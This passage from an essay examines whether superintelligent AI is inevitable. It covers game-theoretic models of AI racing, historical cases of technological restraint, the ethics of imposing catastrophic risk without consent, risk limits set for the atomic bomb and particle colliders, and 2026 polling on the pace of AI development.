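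Cowen's examples support a general habit of accepting new technologies, because most mistakes with them are recoverable. But they provide very little evidence about a technology whose failure might be permanent.

### Four claims inside "inevitable"

Sutton, who divides the history of the universe into four ages ending with designed things, told Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. His argument has four premises:

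1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four, but two are open to doubt. Countries don't need a world government to restrain a technology. Every member of the United Nations has joined the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although that was easier than restraining AI because industry soon found substitutes. And the most intelligent people often don't hold power. The physicists who built the atomic bomb, for example, didn't get to decide how to use it. Humans do have power over gorillas, so a large enough gap in intelligence may well matter. But whether a superintelligence gains power of its own depends on whether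 people can keep control of it, which is the question in dispute.

Even if the argument works, listeners can easily think it proves more than it does. "AI is inevitable" can mean that AI will come, that it will come soon, that nobody can change what form it takes, or that people should welcome it. Sutton's premises support only the claim that it will come.

The claim that the next stage cannot be stopped doesn't include a date. Suppose the chance that someone builds superintelligence is 2 percent each year, a number invented for illustration. The chance is then about 87 percent over a century, but only about 18 percent over ten years. If a treaty halved the yearly chance, superintelligence would still be almost certain in the very long run, but the average wait would double from 50 to 100 years. The evidence that superintelligence might come soon is the recent progress of large language models.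 Sutton thinks these models are a dead end because they imitate people and don't learn from their own experience.

The premises also do not determine what form the next stage takes. Sutton's conclusion allows for either AI or augmented humans. He suggests that people should try to make such changes voluntary, which makes sense only if they can influence what happens.

Sutton encourages people to think positively about succession, but its inevitability would not by itself be a reason to do so. Death has so far been inevitable for everyone, yet most people don't welcome it or hurry towards it. They pay a great deal to delay it by a few years, and Bostrom's case for building superintelligence is based on that desire to live longer.

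### Why companies race towards a bad outcome

Competition gives a more concrete reason to expect that nobody will stop. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a company's chance of being first but leaves less for safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

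An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose safe success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and doom is worth −300 to every company. With a few careful companies, the risk of doom is 20 percent, and winning is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. With many hurried companies, the risk is 40 percent, and winning is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60. But if a rival wins, a company faces the same risk with no chance of the 100, which is worth −120. Winning is therefore 60 better than losing, although every company would be better off if nobody built AGI.

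Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that companies in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology, ask for regulation and still invest billions in it. A rule that binds everyone would remove a risk that no company can remove by itself.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, reaches a similar result about when to deploy AGI. Let V be its value, π the chance that it is safe, D the loss each side suffers in a catastrophe, and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

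deploying first: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π) × D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out. A competitor therefore deploys as soon as V exceeds I / π, however bad the catastrophe would be. With a cost of 10, a loss of 100 and a 90 percent chance of safety, a competitor deploys once the value exceeds about 11, but deployment has a positive expected value only above about 22. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the upper figure would rise to about 122 and the lower one would not change.

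The effect is stronger when each side thinks its own system is safer. If a developer in this example believes that its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 percent, it should deploy first to keep the rival from deploying, even if its own system is worth nothing. Both developers may reason this way, though at least one must be wrong about whose system is safer.

Tan compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy. At a value of 15, deploying first is worth −6.5 and coming second is worth −10, but each side would get 0 if both waited. The model explains why a competitor takes a risk once it believes the other side won't wait. It gives no reason to think the risk is worth taking, and a government that could make both sides wait shouldn't use the race to justify taking it.

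The outcome also depends on payoffs that people can change. If a contract guaranteed the loser a third of the prize, the deployment threshold in the example would rise from 11 to 33. This would eliminate the suicide region and match the threshold that a planner who counted both sides' losses would use.

### Why the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. If that is right, mutual restraint would be unstable even if each side could watch the other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the description is wrong if the risk of doom is high enough, because building a machine that will probably kill its builder is a bad idea even when nobody else is building one.

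Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing to a rival −10 and doom −90, and that two racers have equal chances of winning. One side's expected payoffs are then:

| Risk of doom | Both pause | It builds alone | Both build | Only the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 |

At a 5 percent risk of doom, each side does better by building no matter what the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses, and to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this a "stag hunt", after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for rabbits if they don't trust each other. The game becomes a stag hunt when the risk exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom. Here that threshold is 10 percent. It doesn't depend on how bad it is to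 lose the race, because nobody loses to a rival who has paused.

So a pause can hold without punishment if both sides believe that the risk is high and that the other will keep its word. But either side may not believe one of these things. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent would break an agreement that it would keep if it put the risk at 20 percent. The blog post quotes Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful".

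*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of AI competition. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A country that speeds up because it expects a race may start one that would not otherwise have happened.

### What it would take to slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what makes such a pause difficult. If two companies can each see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop at or before a specific level of danger. A company that stops at that level can count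 on the other to follow, because continuing alone would add more risk than profit. If companies are slow to learn that a competitor has stopped, or if each suspects that the other will never stop, both may race until disaster is certain.

A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the risk is low, both race. When it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, because the leading company controls the danger and would rather pause. This is the opposite of Tan's result, in which the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. In Tan's model someone is about to deploy, whereas here the companies can still respond to each other.

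Companies left to themselves might still tolerate a great deal of danger. Suppose two companies' profits would grow 20 percent a year if they raced and 10 percent if they both slowed to the pace of safety research, and that racing carries a constant risk of catastrophe. In this model, they gain from slowing down together only if that risk is above 10 percent a year, because they count only their own lost profits.

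A binding rule could slow the race to advanced AI far more than one company's restraint could. In the illustrative 18-month race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common limit on research, set only to maximise the three companies' joint payoff, would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow down less. The technology is the same with or without the limit, so the difference in speed comes entirely from how the companies compete.

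Events in 2026 provide evidence both for and against the claim. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Parekh (2026) notes in *'All Together Now' in AI* that Nvidia's chief executive had dissented two days earlier. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Later that month, six American companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit speed, so in his model it doesn't slow the race.

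Delay is also expensive for each company. Willison (2026) relays the argument that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so even a week's delay matters. This gives some support to Cowen's doubts about cooperation, although a failure to agree so far doesn't prove that agreement is impossible.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). These are separate claims, since people could still look for ways to make an infeasible pause feasible, unless it is also undesirable. Lifland disputes both, and wants companies to pause AI research first and then negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei doesn't treat the speed of development as fixed either. His proposals for legislation include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking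 over its own improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Technologies that people slowed or gave up

Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so the method probably isn't far from working in humans, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. The bans have been easy to keep because few people want a clone, and cloning would give a country no power over its neighbours. Dolly was also the only success in 277 attempts, and that failure rate would be intolerable with human babies. Restraint has been less complete in gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, against a broad scientific consensus, and a Chinese court later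 sent him to prison.

Supersonic passenger flight began as a race. President Kennedy announced an American programme in 1963, a day after the airline Pan American took options on the British and French Concorde. Congress stopped funding the American programme in 1971, although Concorde and a Soviet rival were already flying. The United States lost very little by dropping out, because Concorde used so much fuel and made so much noise that few airlines wanted it. Its last passenger flight was in 2003. Governments had greatly overestimated the value of winning, as competitors easily can. But supersonic travel ended more because of poor economics than restraint, and interest has since returned. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban on supersonic flights over land.

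AI differs from both technologies because it already attracts enormous investment and has obvious military uses. Nuclear power is a closer economic comparison. Although it was valuable, regulation, rising costs and fear of accidents reduced its share of the world's electricity from about 17 percent in the 1990s to about 9 percent. This shows that countries can hold back a useful technology for decades. Doing so may also have been a mistake, since many of them burned more coal instead.

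Biological weapons are a closer military comparison to advanced AI. Most countries joined a 1972 treaty that bans them, but the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme for years afterwards. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions one explanation for why armies have rarely used such weapons: they are quite likely to infect the side that uses them. A misaligned superintelligence would also endanger the side that built it, but this won't deter a developer who believes its system is safe.

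These cases are also a biased sample. People remember technologies that transformed the world much better than ones that nobody pursued, which makes progress look harder to stop than it is. Even so, it is hard to find a technology of great commercial and military value that every major power gave up for good. History offers much stronger evidence that countries could delay superintelligence than that they could prevent it forever.

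Whether a delay could be enforced depends partly on hardware. A secret cloning laboratory could fit in a few rooms, but training the most advanced AI takes huge data centres and chips from a handful of manufacturers, so inspectors would know where to look. That advantage will probably shrink, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for any given ability, and a thief can copy a finished model far more easily than a bomb.

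## Deciding who may accept the risk for everyone

A gamble can have a positive expected value and still be wrong to impose on other people. Suppose a company could release a gas that immediately kills one person in ten and adds six years to everyone else's life. People with 40 years left would expect 0.9 × 46 = 41.4 years, a gain of 1.4. Hardly anyone would say the company may release the gas without asking the people affected.

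Surgeons explain the risks and alternatives before asking for consent, and the patient can refuse even if the surgeon thinks that is foolish. A developer who launches superintelligence gives nobody else this choice, and people can't escape the danger by declining to use the product.

Doctors sometimes operate without consent, for example on an unconscious crash victim, because they presume the patient would agree. But they may do this only when they can't ask and waiting would be dangerous. Nothing prevents anyone from asking the public about AI. Developers also share the danger, which may make them more careful but gives them no authority over others, just as being on board gives a bus driver no right to risk the passengers' lives by racing a train to a level crossing.

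### Maximising expected welfare

The economist John Harsanyi defended judging policies by expected welfare alone. He argued that rational, self-interested people would choose the policy with the highest average welfare if they had an equal chance of being anyone it affected, because that average would be their own expected welfare. On this view, consent matters only through its effects. For example, people usually know their own wishes better than officials do, and they would live in fear if others could gamble with their lives without their consent.

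The main objection is that a person's refusal then has no weight of its own. If the gain is large enough to outweigh the fear and resentment, a developer is allowed to override everyone. Harsanyi's imaginary chooser would perhaps accept the gamble, but real people haven't accepted it, and nobody would enforce a contract just because a rational person would have signed it.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on gamma, so whoever picks a single value of gamma for 8 billion people largely decides how much risk they all accept.

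### Justifying the risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. He compares people's complaints one at a time, so small benefits to millions of people can't add up to outweigh one person's death.

Philosophers who apply this idea to risk disagree about when to compare the complaints. Some compare each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Suppose a disease kills one child in 1,000 and a vaccine kills one in a million. Every child has better prospects with the vaccine, including the one it will kill, so on this view compulsory vaccination is justifiable to all of them.

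Others judge a risk by what eventually happens to people. Over enough years, air travel is almost certain to kill somebody on the ground. That person's complaint is far stronger than any one passenger's wish to save a few hours, so this view seems to forbid air travel. That is a strong reason to doubt the view.

Judging by prospects avoids that result but permits plans that are certain to kill many people, as long as nobody knows in advance who they will be. If everyone had 40 years left, this standard would permit the gas. In a real population it would not, because a 20-year-old with 60 years left would expect only 0.9 × 66 = 59.4 years with the gas and could reasonably object, even though people would gain on average.

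The old and the sick may want advanced AI launched early, and the poor may gain more from an early launch than the rich, so a risk that is justifiable to one person may not be justifiable to another. If a successful launch gave everyone 1,400 more years of life, as Bostrom assumes, a launch with a 10 percent risk would raise life expectancy even for most 20-year-olds. But they could still reject it if a later launch would be safer, or if they care more about the survival of their children and country than about living for centuries.

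### Consent through institutions

Under the strictest consent rule, nobody may endanger anyone who hasn't agreed to it. This would forbid most technology, including cars, since drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them. If one person in a million objected to a new technology, 8,000 people around the world could each veto it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick, a strong defender of individual rights, considered letting people take some risks with others if they compensate anyone they harm, but after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

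A veto also harms people who didn't choose it, because some of those who die during a delay would have preferred an early launch. People who want to enforce a long delay therefore need authority for it too. Defenders of delay can answer that a failed launch kills people, whereas delay only lets them die, but this distinction is weaker if a government forbids a technology that would have saved them, because it has then blocked a rescue.

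The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a less strict rule, under which a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Pedestrians accept some danger from traffic because they also get ambulances, deliveries and the right to drive, under rules that apply to everyone. Superintelligence doesn't meet this standard yet, because a few companies create the danger and no rule guarantees everyone else a share of the gains.

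Societies use elected governments, courts and treaties in place of individual consent. People who lose a vote have to accept the result, partly because they can try to reverse it at the next election. That reason doesn't apply if the decision might kill them all before then. A national election also excludes most of the people at risk, since Americans are only about 4 percent of humanity, and children and future generations can't vote anywhere.

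The most serious objection to this position is that a fair process can still approve a reckless gamble or forbid a good one. Häggström's demand for a solid majority of the world's population would make a reckless launch less likely, but it would also make safe launches harder. I find no way around this trade-off in the three positions. It is reasonable to require more agreement for a launch than for a one-year pause, because the next vote can end a pause, although ending it would not help people who had died in the meantime.

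### Igniting the atmosphere

A few physicists have already had to judge a danger to everyone. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely, because the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it.

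Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They found that the losses exceeded the gains at any temperature. But they ended by writing that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental evidence made further work "highly desirable".

According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that is about 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability. The physicists' calculation compared energy gained with energy lost and didn't produce a probability, so the remaining danger was that they had made a mistake.

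American weapon designers made such a mistake in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing to the yield. Wartime secrecy had also prevented anyone outside the bomb project from checking the earlier calculation or objecting to Compton's limit.

### Particle colliders

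In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, critics feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory asked four physicists to review the danger. They had theoretical reasons to rule it out. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

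Three other physicists used evidence from stars to calculate that the chance of the collider causing a catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million. If cosmic rays made strangelets in space, some would fall into stars and make them explode, and astronomers would see more explosions than they do.

The physicist Adrian Kent argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) that these limits were not small for a disaster of this size. With 6 billion people then alive, a limit of 2 in 100 million allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. Kent thought the risk should be no more than about 1 in 10 billion a year to be consistent with policy on radiation hazards, even without counting future generations. He also objected that physicists and administrators had set the criteria without involving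 risk-management professionals or representatives of the public.

Kent was criticising upper limits on the risk, not best estimates of it. The reviewers believed the true risk was far below these limits, but they couldn't prove it with the evidence from the Moon and stars.

The American judge Richard Posner objected in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that nobody had compared the collider's costs with its benefits. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure. At an illustrative risk of one in 10 million a year, the expected loss is $60 million a year, and the benefits of the research would have to exceed that. Posner also doubted that particle physicists could judge the matter impartially.

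The collider ran for about 25 years without a disaster. That doesn't refute Kent, since it would almost certainly have done so even if the risk had been 1 in 100,000.

Ord and two colleagues later pointed out that a safety argument is only as reliable as the people who make it. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 10,000. The total risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Nobody has even a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

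### Limits on ordinary risks

Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It considers a risk below 1 in 1 million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

| Standard or estimate | Chance of death for each person |
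|---|---|
| British limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Compton's limit for the atomic bomb | 3 in 1,000,000 in total |
| Upper limit for the collider, from stars | 1 in 50,000,000 in total |
| Kent's standard for the collider | 1 in 10,000,000,000 a year |
| Ord's estimate for AI | 1 in 10 over a century |
| AI ceiling of 1 percent a month for one company | 1 in 9 a year |

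The figures for AI assume that an existential catastrophe kills everyone. Ord's estimate is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. A ceiling of 1 percent a month would let one AI company expose each person to more than 1,000 times the British limit on risk to the public.

The comparison is partly unfair, because a safety limit for a chemical plant doesn't account for benefits as large as a cure for cancer, which AI might provide. Doctors use much more dangerous treatments on patients who would otherwise die, and Bostrom would say that everyone alive is in that position. But those patients agree to the treatment, and not everyone has agreed to the risk from AI.

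In another way, the comparison is too lenient, because regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. The British authority considers a risk of more than 1 in 5,000 a year intolerable for an accident that kills 50 people or more. If that limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be about 1 in 800 billion a year for an accident that kills 8 billion people. Asteroids alone probably pose a greater risk than that, so ordinary rules can't supply a sensible limit for AI, but they do show that its developers are asking for an enormous exception.

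### What the public thinks

Americans mostly think AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults whether AI is advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace", with "not sure" as a fourth option. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI development in early May, and about three weeks later it asked 1,604 adult citizens a similar question (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*). In September, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults about AI technology in the United States (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

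| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | 25% | 8% | 3% |

The fall from 71 to 65 percent between the YouGov polls probably doesn't mean people became less worried. Everyone in the first poll chose one of the three speeds, but about 12 percent in the second did not. Among those who chose one in the second poll, 74 percent said too quickly.

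Most Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll by Quinnipiac University, found that 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

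Answers about extinction depend heavily on the wording. In the same poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. But in a survey of 3,008 registered voters, Jain (2026) found that 27 percent thought extinction from AI likely. When YouGov asked whether everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, 22 percent agreed and 50 percent disagreed. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent could be concerned, call extinction unlikely and disagree with YouGov's statement without contradicting themselves.

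Many Americans hope for some of the same benefits as Bostrom and Jones. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 48 percent put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. The most common fear was job loss, at 64 percent. In Pew's sample, 40 percent expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, and 16 percent expected it to be positive.

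The people building AI expect far more from it than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares US adults with Anthropic's staff. It reports that 39 percent of the public and 91 percent of staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

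*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) ("A study of differences in expectations of AI progress by 2030"), a Korean summary of the study, reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff were surveyed in August. The researchers also put each person's answers into an economic model, and the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for staff. So the people taking the risk expect a much larger gain than the people they expose to it. Staff may know more about the technology, but their careers, and often their shares, also depend on its success.

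### Opinion and consent

Polls can't determine how dangerous superintelligence is, just as a vote in 1942 couldn't have determined whether an atomic bomb would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Polls that ask about the pace of AI development also don't show how much risk people would accept for a longer life, since someone who answers "too quickly" may be worried about jobs or fake videos.

Polls count against any claim that Americans have already agreed to the present pace, or that AI companies speak for them. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), only 5 percent of respondents said that people or organisations that represent their interests are leading AI development, while 47 percent said they aren't, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Most of the rest said they didn't know enough to judge.

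It is less clear whom the public would trust instead. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter controls, found that Americans would most like international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to decide on advanced AI, with companies in fourth place. Yet in the Pew Research Center's survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 59 percent who had little or none in companies to act responsibly. A Fox News poll described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found little agreement on who should regulate AI.

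People may not have thought about the question for long, either. Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's survey ranked AI among their top two issues. A citizens' assembly would give a better idea of what people would accept on reflection. Ireland asked 99 randomly chosen citizens to study abortion law, hear from experts and make recommendations before its 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI could ask its members how high a launch risk they would accept, and how many years they would wait to reduce it.

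The assembly's members would have to come from many countries, because Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that majorities in most of the more than 30 countries it tracks think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic. A global assembly might therefore accept more risk than an American one.
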